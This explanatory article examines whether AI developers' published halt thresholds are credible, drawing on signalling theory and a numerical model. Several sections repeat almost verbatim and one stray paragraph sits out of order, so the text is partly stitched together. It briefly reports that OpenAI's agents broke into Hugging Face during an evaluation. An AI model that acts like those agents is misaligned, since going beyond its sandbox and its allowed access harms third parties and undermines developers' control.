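# The credibility of AI developers' published thresholds for halting deployment

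## What a halt threshold promises

A halt threshold is a published level of capability at which an AI developer says it will stop deploying or developing a model until stated safeguards exist. A capability is something a model can do or help a person do, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network unaided or guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which also describe how they test models and what protections they apply. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

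The developer writes the threshold, can usually change it, and runs most of the tests. Outsiders see the promise but little of the evidence behind it. So it is not obvious what they should conclude from the promise about how dangerous the developer thinks its next models will be, or what the developer will do when those models arrive.

### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the standard form of the promise. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if they are not. Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea in 2023 and privately urged companies to adopt it, so the paper is an advocate's account, though it is fairly candid about the limits of voluntary promises.

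His worked example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer of such a model must ensure that even determined users reliably fail to get this advice from it, and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and strip out its protections. A developer that cannot ensure both should neither deploy the model nor even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development earlier, at the first warning signs.

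Karnofsky found this form of commitment attractive partly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same text. A signer who expects the specified capability next year expects real safeguards to follow, while one who thinks it will never arrive expects to run a few tests and carry on. This makes agreement easier, but it also means that a signature does not show which of these the signer believes.

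### OpenAI's clause on Critical capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) contains one of the plainest halt clauses. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

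In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In either case, the developer is to "halt further development".

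Under the safeguard half of the clause, the halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In the cybersecurity entry, OpenAI has to specify "standards" for these. On the literal wording, OpenAI could end the halt by writing a document, without putting the safeguards in place.

Elsewhere, OpenAI's framework goes further and requires a system that reaches Critical to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The most natural reading of the two passages together is probably that OpenAI halts development until it knows which safeguards would be sufficient, then continues only with those safeguards in place. But the word "halt" applies only until the safeguards are specified, and in April 2025 OpenAI had not specified them. Its appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level. AI Lab Watch's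 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reading of the new text, likewise described the responses to Critical thresholds as "not yet specified".

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board may reverse that decision. Amendments to the framework go through the same process. In April 2025, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so the terms of its promise would probably change before they applied to any model. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

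There are several ways to carry on without breaching the April 2025 text:

- The leadership can conclude that the model falls short of the threshold.
- It can conclude that the safeguards are good enough, or accept whatever risk remains.
- It can amend the framework.
- It can use the competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has gone ahead with a comparable model. OpenAI allows itself this only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's move, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival.

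Karnofsky had suggested roughly this last kind of escape clause for early voluntary commitments because he worried that careful developers would otherwise halt while careless ones overtook them. The worry is reasonable, but a promise with such a clause depends on other companies' behaviour as well as on the model's capabilities.

### Release, internal use and training

"Halting" can refer to different activities. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, in which the company trains and tests a model in sealed-off computing environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment, in which outsiders get access. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

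A promise about one of these stages doesn't cover the others. A company that promises not to release a dangerous model may still train a stronger one, or let its staff use the model it is withholding. Some of the danger exists well before release, because thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights and the model can do damage from inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI concluded that sealed environments alone are not enough.

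Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the safeguards required and the stage at which they apply depend on the type and level of risk. At the High level for biology, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment, plus security controls to protect the model. At the High level for cybersecurity, it adds safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment. For self-improvement, the specific guideline at High covers only security controls. At Critical, the halt applies to "further development", which plainly includes more training, but it is much less clear whether employees may keep using a model whose training has stopped.

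Other developers draw the lines in other places. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The two groups overlap less than the totals suggest:

| What the framework has conditions for halting | Developers |
| --- | --- |
| Deployment and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
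| Deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

These counts group together very different statements. Microsoft says it will pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if it cannot achieve the required protections against misuse, and pauses development if it cannot achieve the required security. Google DeepMind gives examples of circumstances in which it would deem the risk acceptable. xAI will deploy a system if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This criterion is easy to check, but it covers only one benchmark.

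In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. The low scores may partly reflect how young the field is. The researchers also found that most of the companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development, which is more troubling for anyone relying on a halt clause. Such wording may leave outsiders unable to tell afterwards whether a company kept its commitment.

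### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and METR published a broader proposal for such policies later that month. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. They pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

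Publication then stalled. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve that December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their promise to publish one, even though a missing document is about the easiest kind of breach to observe. And in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

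Legislators have made the frameworks less voluntary. California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The California law refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, so the company still sets them.

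### Who reads the promise

OpenAI wrote that it wanted the public, governments and its industry peers to be able to trust that it would follow its framework. Employees, customers and investors read the framework too, and these audiences don't all want the same thing from it.

Governments want to know whether a dangerous capability is close enough to prepare for, and whether they can rely on the company to stop or need a law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for some of this information. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers must estimate when they might build models that exceed their highest risk tier. Rivals would like to know whether the developer would match their own restraint, and whether they could gain ground if it halted. Employees see more of the evidence than outsiders do, but they may still wonder whether the company would heed the safety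 team's objections when a launch date is at stake. OpenAI lets its employees request summaries of test results and raise concerns about violations.

A business that builds its product on a model needs to know whether the developer might withdraw that model or delay the next one, and what liability comes with using it. Investors lose money if a halt reduces sales, but they could lose far more in a catastrophe. Investors and regulators read the same published text, and a threshold that is easy to escape might reassure an investor for the same reason it would alarm a regulator.

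### Belief and follow-through

All these readers lack the developer's private risk information, which is what the developer knows and they don't about how near and how dangerous a capability is. Someone selling a used car knows about the gearbox from years of driving it, while the buyer gets a short test drive. An AI developer similarly has unreleased models, internal test results and forecasts of what its next training run will produce.

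Someone selling a used car can say that it has never given any trouble. Economists call this cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make, whether it is true or false. The seller can also offer to pay for all repairs in the first year. That is a costly signal, an action that informs observers because it costs some kinds of sender more than others. The offer would cost the owner of a bad car far more than the owner of a sound one. A new coat of paint also costs money, but it costs both owners the same, so the buyer learns nothing about the gearbox from it.

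Time inconsistency occurs when a plan that is best for an actor when announced is no longer best for that actor when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a parent tells two quarrelling children that one more fight will cancel the family holiday. The threat is sensible when the parent makes it, because it may well prevent the fight. But if the children fight anyway, cancelling would spoil the parent's holiday too, so the parent would now rather go, even if the threat was sincere.

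A halt threshold is a little like a repair warranty, except that the developer also judges whether the threshold has been crossed and can change the terms after publishing them. Outsiders therefore have to ask separately what the threshold reveals about the developer's beliefs and whether the developer will keep to it. A developer may sincerely fear a capability and publish a threshold for it, then break the promise once a finished model and a waiting market have changed its incentives. Another may keep its promise for years because it chose a threshold it never expected any model to approach.

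The answers depend on each other in one respect. If everyone expects a developer to ignore its threshold without penalty, the developer loses nothing by publishing one, whatever it believes about the risk, and the promise is cheap talk. A threshold can work as a costly signal only if the developer expects to lose something by it later, through halting or failing to halt, and the size of that expected loss depends on what the developer believes about the risk.

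## What publishing a threshold can reveal about private risk estimates

A developer risks more by publishing a halt threshold if it expects that one of its models will be found to have reached the threshold within the year than if it thinks this unlikely. So outsiders may be able to infer something about a developer's private forecast from its willingness to publish. How much they can infer depends mainly on how much the developer would lose by halting or by breaking its promise to halt.

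In Fearon's games, by contrast, leaders never bluff, meaning they never create costs for themselves and then fail to respond when challenged. I think the results differ because of what the audience rewards.

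## What publishing a threshold can reveal about private risk estimates

A developer gives up very little when it first publishes a halt threshold. It stands to lose more later, if one of its models is found to have reached the threshold and it has to stop deployment or break its word. A developer that thinks this unlikely risks less by publishing than one that expects it within the year, so outsiders may be able to infer something about a developer's private forecast from its willingness to publish. How much they can infer depends mainly on how much the developer would lose by stopping or breaking its word.

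### How a cost can carry information

The standard account of costly signals comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree but not how able she is. Spence assumed that able people can get a degree with less effort than others. If the extra pay justifies the effort only for able people, only they will get degrees, and employers will be right to pay them more, even if the degree taught nothing useful. Economists call this a separating outcome, because people of different ability act differently and so reveal their ability. If the extra pay is high enough that everyone gets a degree, the outcome is called pooling, and employers learn nothing about ability from the degree.

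*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk, in which any message is equally easy to send whether or not it is true, can be informative only to the extent that the two sides want similar things. In the paper's best-known example, a sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it higher by a fixed amount b. If the sender is an AI developer and the receiver is a regulator, the number could be how safe the developer's next model will be, and the action how much freedom the regulator gives the developer. When b is 0.01, the developer can credibly convey up to seven grades of safety. When b is 0.12, it can convey only two, with the dividing line at 0.26. Once b reaches 0.25, the developer's temptation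 to exaggerate is so strong that the regulator can learn nothing from the message.

Governments have a related problem when they want an adversary to believe a threat. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two solutions. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie hands by taking a public stand, so that voters will punish the leader for backing down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes Fearon's definition, under which tying hands "entails no costs if no challenge materializes".

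A halt threshold ties hands in this sense, because it costs the developer nothing unless it is triggered. But an adversary decides whether to challenge Fearon's leader, whereas a developer's threshold is triggered by its own training runs, and the developer has private information about how likely that is. A threshold therefore resembles the used-car warranty more than the degree. Quek notes that Spence later separated the two cases, using the term "contingent contract" for deals that rely on the buyer directly observing the quality afterwards.

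### How a cost can carry information

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard account of costly signals. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree, but not how able she is. Spence supposed that getting a degree takes able people less effort than it takes others. If the extra pay justifies the effort only for able people, only they will get degrees, and employers will be right to pay graduates more, even if the degree taught them nothing useful. Economists call this a separating outcome, because people of different ability make different choices, which reveal their ability. If the extra pay is high enough that everyone gets a degree, the outcome is called pooling, and employers learn nothing about ability from the degree.

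*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no reward or penalty in themselves, can be informative, but only to the extent that the sender and receiver want similar things. In the paper's best-known example, a sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it higher by a fixed amount b. Suppose the number is how safe a developer's next model will be, and the action is how much freedom a regulator gives the developer. If b is 0.01, the developer can credibly convey up to seven grades of safety. If b is 0.12, it can convey only two, with the dividing line at 0.26. Once b reaches 0.25, the developer's temptation to exaggerate is so strong that the regulator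 can learn nothing from the message.

Governments have a related problem when they want an adversary to believe a threat. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two solutions. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie hands by taking a public stand, so that voters will punish the leader for backing down later. Tying hands, as Fearon defines it, "entails no costs if no challenge materializes" (quoted in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek 2020).

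A halt threshold ties hands in this sense, because the developer loses nothing unless the threshold is triggered. But an adversary decides whether to challenge Fearon's leader, whereas a developer's own training runs determine whether its threshold is triggered, and the developer has private information about how likely that is. A threshold therefore resembles the used-car warranty more than the degree. Quek notes that Spence later separated the two cases, using the term "contingent contract" for deals that rely on the buyer later observing the quality directly.

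### A model with two kinds of developer

The small model below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real company.

Suppose a developer is one of two kinds, and outsiders think each equally likely. A low-risk developer privately puts the chance of meeting the trigger before its safeguards are ready at p = 0.1, and a high-risk developer puts it at p = 0.6. Once the trigger is met, either kind loses C = 10 by halting, or R by carrying on in breach of the published threshold. The next section covers what determines these losses in practice. For now, R can be anything from zero upwards.

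The developer may also put some weight, h, on the harm that continuing might do. The model starts with h = 0. Finally, the developer values its reputation at 3 times the probability outsiders assign to its p being low. Outsiders assume that a developer that doesn't publish is high-risk, so its reputation is worth 0.

A developer that has published and then meets the trigger will choose whichever is cheaper, halting or breaching. Its expected cost of publishing is therefore

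p × min(R, max(C − h, 0)).

Halting costs the developer C but also avoids a harm it cares about, h, so the net cost of halting is C − h. If h is larger than C, the developer would have halted without any promise, so the promise costs it nothing, which is why this term has a minimum of zero in the formula. With h = 0, the expected cost is p × R until R reaches 10, and p × 10 after that.

When the breach cost R is low, both high-risk and low-risk developers can gain by publishing. If both do, outsiders learn nothing and still put the chance that a publisher is low-risk at one half, so publishing earns a reputation worth 1.5. A high-risk developer loses 0.6R by publishing, so publishing is worthwhile for it as long as R is no more than 2.5. A low-risk developer loses only 0.1R, so it gains from publishing too.

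When R is above 2.5, high-risk developers would lose by publishing if all of them did it, so some don't publish. But if none of them published, publishing would prove that a developer was low-risk and earn the full 3 in reputation, so a high-risk developer would gain by publishing as long as 0.6R is less than 3. High-risk developers therefore publish just often enough that the gain in reputation equals the expected loss of 0.6R. If they publish with probability q, outsiders' probability that a publisher is low-risk is 1/(1 + q). Setting 3/(1 + q) equal to 0.6R gives q = 5/R − 1. With R = 4, for example, a quarter of high-risk developers publish, outsiders are 80 percent confident that a publisher is low-risk, and a high-risk publisher's gain in reputation and expected loss are both 2.4.

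This probability falls to zero at R = 5, and above that only low-risk developers publish. They still wouldn't keep the promise while R is below 10, because they would lose less by breaching it than by halting.

| Breach cost R | Who publishes | Outsiders' estimate of the chance that a publisher meets the trigger | What the publisher does if it meets the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 2.5 | Both kinds | 35% | Carries on |
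| 2.5 to 5 | Low-risk always, high-risk with probability 5/R − 1 | Falls from 35% to 10% | Carries on |
| 5 to 10 | Low-risk only | 10% | Carries on |
| 10 or more | Low-risk only | 10% | Halts |

These results depend on how outsiders interpret silence. If they drew no conclusion from whether a developer published a threshold, even a small disadvantage to publishing would deter every developer. That outcome would also be stable, and it may roughly describe the situation before the first frameworks appeared in 2023.

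### Informative promises that the developer would break

When R is between 5 and 10 in the table, publishing a threshold shows that a developer's risk is low, but the developer would not halt if it met the trigger. At R = 7, a low-risk developer accepts an expected loss of 0.7 to gain a reputation worth 3, while a high-risk developer would face an expected loss of 4.2 and does not publish. Outsiders correctly conclude that a developer that publishes has only a 10 percent chance of meeting the trigger. If it does meet the trigger, it carries on, because it would lose 7 from a breach and 10 from a halt. A government can learn a lot from such a threshold about how soon to prepare for a capability, but it should expect the developer not to stop.

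In Fearon's games, by contrast, leaders never bluff, meaning they don't create costs for themselves and then fail to respond to a challenge. The difference probably comes from what the audience rewards. Fearon's adversary cares whether the leader will fight, so a threat that the leader would abandon gains very little. The developer's audience rewards a low p before anyone knows whether the developer will keep its promise. If outsiders gave credit only for promises they expected the developer to keep, publishing would gain the developer nothing until R reached 10.

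Bluffing can also return in models of war when a single act both sinks costs and ties hands, as Slantchev (2005) showed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Mobilisation does both, because the government pays for it whether or not war follows, and it improves the odds of winning. Safety frameworks combine the two in a similar way, since a developer pays for testing and security now and promises to halt later.

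### Why publishing is not a warning

In the model, a company's promise to stop if its AI systems can help build biological weapons is evidence that the company doesn't think such systems are close. A reader might reasonably infer the opposite. But developers that expect to reach the trigger have the most reason to stay silent, so those most willing to publish are the ones that don't expect to reach it.

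This holds even if the audience favors high-risk developers. Investors might, because a model that can break into hardened networks can probably do plenty of profitable work too. A high-risk developer would then want to advertise how close it is to dangerous capabilities. But a low-risk developer can publish the same threshold at a sixth of the expected cost, so whenever publishing is worthwhile for the high-risk developer, it is worthwhile for the low-risk one as well. As long as both kinds face the same C and R and have the same h, publishing can never raise outsiders' estimate of p. A developer that wants to warn the public needs another way, such as releasing its test results.

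A low p is also less reassuring than it looks. Since p is the chance of meeting the trigger before safeguards are ready, a low p might mean that the capability is years away, or that it is close and the safeguards are nearly finished. And because p measures only likelihood, outsiders can't use it to judge how much damage the capability could do.

A developer also chooses where to set its threshold. A high-risk developer could pick a more extreme capability that it has only a 10 percent chance of reaching, so that publishing would burden it no more than it would burden a low-risk developer. Outsiders can compare two publishers only if their thresholds describe roughly the same level of capability. That is hard to judge when one framework refers to hardened critical systems and another to a score on a set of restricted questions.

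Publishing is even less informative if everyone does it. An early edition of METR's comparison covered three developers, and all three had conditions for halting. This is consistent with pooling, but also with all three having a low p. Where the law requires a large developer to publish a framework, as in California, outsiders learn nothing from the framework's existence and have to look at the level of the threshold and the terms attached to it.

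### Developers that would stop anyway

So far the developer has given no weight of its own to the harm. Now suppose that a high-risk developer gives it a weight of h = 12. After the trigger, the developer would lose 10 by halting but avoid the larger harm, so it would halt with or without a published promise. It therefore loses nothing by publishing, however large R is, and gains some reputation.

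This means outsiders can no longer infer that every publisher is low-risk when R is above 5. Let R be 8, and suppose that half of all high-risk developers have h = 12 while everyone else has h = 0. Low-risk developers publish, and so do the high-risk developers with h = 12. The other high-risk developers don't, because publishing would bring them an expected loss of 4.8. Only two thirds of publishers are then low-risk, so outsiders' estimate of the chance that a publisher meets the trigger rises from 10 percent to about 27 percent.

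The same threshold could therefore mean that danger is far off or that the developer would stop. A government has time in the first case but shouldn't count on the promise, while in the second it has less time but can expect a halt. In the example, concerned developers that would halt make up a third of all publishers but three quarters of those that meet the trigger. Raising the penalty for a breach doesn't help outsiders tell the two kinds of developer apart, because a developer that intends to stop has no reason to fear it.

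### When everyone keeps the promise

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models states and reaches almost the reverse of the result for R between 5 and 10. It asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and its adversary doesn't know which. The state chooses a penalty m that it will suffer if it later exploits overwhelming power. The adversary sees m and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If there is no war, the state gains the power and decides whether to use it. An aggressive state gains V by using it, before any penalty, and a restrained one gains nothing.

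If m is at least V, there is an outcome in which both kinds of state accept the penalty and neither exploits its power. The adversary can then trust the promise, but doesn't learn which kind of state it faces. In the basic game, no value of m can separate the two kinds, because an aggressive state can always accept the penalty to avoid war, and then either take V − m or hold back and lose nothing. It always prefers the better of these options to war. Separation is possible only if an aggressive state would rather fight early than leave its power unused, and if m exceeds V by at least the cost of the war.

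The states in this game may keep a promise that reveals nothing about them, whereas the developer at R = 7 makes a revealing promise that it wouldn't keep. The main reason is that the two kinds of state want different things but are equally likely to get the chance to break their promise, since every state that avoids war gets that chance. If both kinds of developer had p = 0.6 and the same h, publishing a threshold wouldn't distinguish them either.

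The condition for keeping a promise, that the penalty must outweigh the temptation, carries over well to developers. For them, it means that R must be at least C − h. Patell and Guest also worry that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial beside the power that AI brings. A developer's penalty might likewise look trivial if a model that meets the trigger turns out to be very valuable.

The threat of war in the game has no counterpart for developers, since a developer that stays silent loses only some reputation. In the game, both kinds of state badly want to prevent war, and an aggressive state gains more by preventing it than a restrained one does. Patell and Guest therefore find that sunk costs reveal nothing, because an aggressive state will accept at least as large a cost as a restrained one. A sunk cost wouldn't reveal p for developers either, because both kinds of developer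 would get the same benefit and so accept the same cost.

Patell and Guest add that a state's character can change, through new leaders or through the same leaders changing their minds. They calculate that the adversary will start a war despite the signal if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is greater than c divided by what the adversary would lose in an attack. This assumes that a state that turns aggressive would attack. It wouldn't in the outcome where m already outweighs V, so the change matters only if the new leaders value the prize above the penalty. Developers can change in the same way. One that publishes with h = 12 and later gets a chief executive with h = 0 will still halt if R is 10 or more, but not if R is 8.

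All of this assumes the sender already knows something when it makes the promise. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025), in *Signaling with Commitment*, study a sender that binds itself before it learns anything. In their example, an organisation handles internal complaints, and outsiders see only whether it acts on or dismisses each one. Outsiders can punish the organisation when they suspect it has dismissed a valid complaint, but the punishment harms it less than acting would. It therefore dismisses every complaint if it decides case by case, but if it can bind itself to a procedure in advance, it will sometimes act on valid complaints, as long as these are neither too common nor too rare, because this makes its dismissals more believable.

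A developer that could bind itself to a threshold might benefit in a similar way. Releasing a system would reassure people, because they would know that the developer would have halted in at least some of the bad cases. But developers usually have some private information when they write a threshold, and they can rewrite it when they learn more. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy, even if readers got the impression that it couldn't. For now, the model leaves out what a developer loses by rewriting a threshold.

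### Other costs a developer could pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It uses the same four kinds of cost as Quek, who sorts them by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on later events. The last column of the table below applies the numerical model to each kind.

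| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's examples in AI | What it could reveal about a developer's p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Public commitments to test models | A low p, if breaking the promise costs enough |
| Sunk | At once, whatever happens | Testing facilities, licensing requirements | Nothing, if both kinds of developer pay and gain the same |
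| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Sustained verification, accounting for AI chips | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Reducible | At once, but it can recover some of the cost | More interpretable models | A low p, if meeting the trigger reduces what it recovers |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. This is looser than Spence's idea, which requires the expected loss to differ between kinds of sender. At R = 2, a developer suffers a loss if it breaks its promise, but outsiders still learn nothing from the promise.

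The brief treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had released a comparable one as an instalment cost. Anthropic gave up sales by waiting, whereas a developer with a halt threshold may never have to give up anything. But such a delay is probably better evidence of how much a company cares about avoiding a race than of how soon it expects a dangerous capability, since it would lose the same sales whether it expected that capability soon or much later.

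Spending on safeguards may be more revealing. A safeguard that removes the need to halt is worth six times as much to a developer with p = 0.6 as to one with p = 0.1, if they face the same costs after the trigger. Heavy early spending could therefore warn outsiders of a high p, which a published threshold does not do. But companies also buy security for ordinary commercial reasons, so outsiders would need to know what the money was for.

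CSET's categories come from work that, according to CSET's Dewey Murdick, looked primarily at government entities and included OpenAI and Anthropic as a corporate case (Axios, 2023). CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. A government that abandons a public position might lose an election or an ally. A developer that abandons its threshold might lose staff or customers, but it might also please investors who never wanted it to halt.

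There is some experimental evidence that small penalties don't persuade people. In controlled experiments on international signalling, Quek found that tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs improved credibility only when the costs were high, while reducible costs improved it even when they were low. The result for tied hands fits the bottom range of the model, where outsiders learn nothing from a small R. But it concerns how people perceive signals between states, so it can't show where the dividing line would fall for an AI company.

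### When the reward changes the signal

In the model, the reward for a good reputation is fixed. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) gives reasons to expect a signal's meaning to change as people start rewarding it. The paper starts with a game in which a sender sees a coin land and sends one of two messages, and both players gain if the receiver works out whether it was heads or tails. With feedback over repeated rounds, they settle on a shared code, even if the messages meant nothing at first. Rosenstock then adds costs and conflicting interests, but discusses them in prose and doesn't solve a model of AI developers.

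She concludes that a signal can work either because the sender gives something up to send it or because it is hard to fake. She draws on a model that she and Cailin O'Connor published in 2018, in which players who have betrayed a partner can apologise. Either property allows cooperation to survive despite insincere apologisers, but only if the same players meet often enough and some risk accepting an apology. Developers' halt thresholds offer much less opportunity to learn, because there are few developers, they rarely meet a trigger, and a developer may rewrite its threshold before anyone has seen what it does on reaching it.

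Her other conclusion is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The numerical model shows how this could happen. If the value of a good reputation rises from 3 to 6, both kinds of developer publish until R reaches 5, and they don't separate fully until R reaches 10. If it rises to 9, at least half of high-risk developers publish however large R becomes, because they can always halt instead of breaching and so never expect to lose more than 6. Customers and governments that reward developers more generously for publishing may therefore learn less from it.

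Rosenstock doubts that asking for credible commitments is the right approach, because everyone wants the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following through. She suggests also looking at what organisations reveal through their ordinary business, and at practices such as allowing audits. For a developer that has published a halt threshold, that might mean checking whether it has started building the safeguards it would need to resume deployment.

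## Why a promise to halt may be broken, and what breaking it costs

In the numerical model, a developer that meets its trigger halts only if its halting cost C is no greater than its breach cost R plus h, the weight it gives to the harm:

C ≤ R + h.

So far, C and R have been fixed numbers that the developer knew when it published its threshold. Real developers don't know either number at that point, because C depends heavily on how close rivals are when the developer meets the trigger, and R depends on whether anyone can see the breach and is willing to act on it.

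### What a developer loses by halting

A developer that halts deployment loses the model's sales, along with any customers who move to a rival and stay there. Halting development usually costs more, because the next model will be late too, and the developer keeps paying for researchers and computing capacity it can't fully use.

Developers do accept some of these costs. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was pausing internal training or holding back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slowed releases. Safeguards that make a halt unnecessary also cost money. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. But C is probably much smaller for a company that chooses how long to pause than for one that must stop until it solves a problem it may not know how to solve.

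Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account of time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government encourages new products by promising inventors patents, which give them a temporary monopoly. Once the products exist, the government could make them cheaper by cancelling the patents, and the inventors can't undo their work. If the government always does what looks best at the time, it will cancel the patents. Inventors will expect this and invent less. This can happen even if nobody lies and nothing unexpected happens. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments can do better by following rules than by choosing the best policy each time.

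A developer with a halt threshold is in a similar position. Publishing the threshold brings it trust, and perhaps lighter regulation, long before it reaches the threshold. Halting at that point protects whatever trust remains but can't earn the original benefits again. This is why the low-risk developer at R = 7 gained by publishing but would not have halted.

A sincere promise can also fail because circumstances change. Suppose R = 8 and h = 0, and the developer expects C to be 3. It intends to halt, and an outsider who read its internal emails would find nothing to contradict the promise. But by the time it meets the trigger, two rivals are about to release comparable models, and it would lose most of its large customers if it delayed for six months. C is now 10, so the developer does not halt.

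A more careful developer would allow for this when deciding whether to publish. Suppose it thinks C is equally likely to be 3 or 10. If it meets the trigger, it will lose 3 by halting in the first case and 8 by breaching in the second, an average of 5.5. The expected loss from publishing is therefore 0.55 for a low-risk developer and 3.3 for a high-risk one. A good reputation is worth 3, so only the low-risk developer publishes. Outsiders can still learn something about p from the threshold, but the developer will keep its promise only if C turns out to be 3.

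A developer may well have a lot to lose by halting just when halting matters. If the leading developers reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, a developer that reaches its threshold for halting will often have rivals close behind. The size of its lead is probably a better guide to whether it will halt than how sincere its executives sound.

### The case for an escape clause

A promise that nobody can ever set aside binds even when keeping it would do harm. Susanne Lohmann studied this problem in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, politicians appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do, but they can overrule the banker at a cost. In ordinary times, overruling isn't worth the cost, so the banker keeps inflation low and the public expects this. After a severe shock, the politicians would overrule a banker who refused to adjust, so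 the banker adjusts just enough to avoid this. Lohmann found that the best cost is above zero but finite. If overruling had no cost, the public wouldn't expect low inflation, and if it were impossible, the economy would suffer unnecessarily after severe shocks.

Every halt threshold with a finite R already works a little like this. With R = 8 and h = 0, the developer halts when C is 8 or less, and breaks its promise and bears R when C is higher. But Lohmann's shocks hurt the whole economy, so the public benefits from some flexibility. C is the developer's private loss. It might be high because a careless rival is about to release the same dangerous capability, and then a lone halt would protect few people. It might also be high because the model would be extremely profitable, which gives the public no reason to want the promise broken.

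A competitor clause is meant to distinguish these cases. It releases the developer from its promise to halt if a rival's conduct has made halting less useful, but not merely because halting is expensive.

### Competitor clauses in current frameworks

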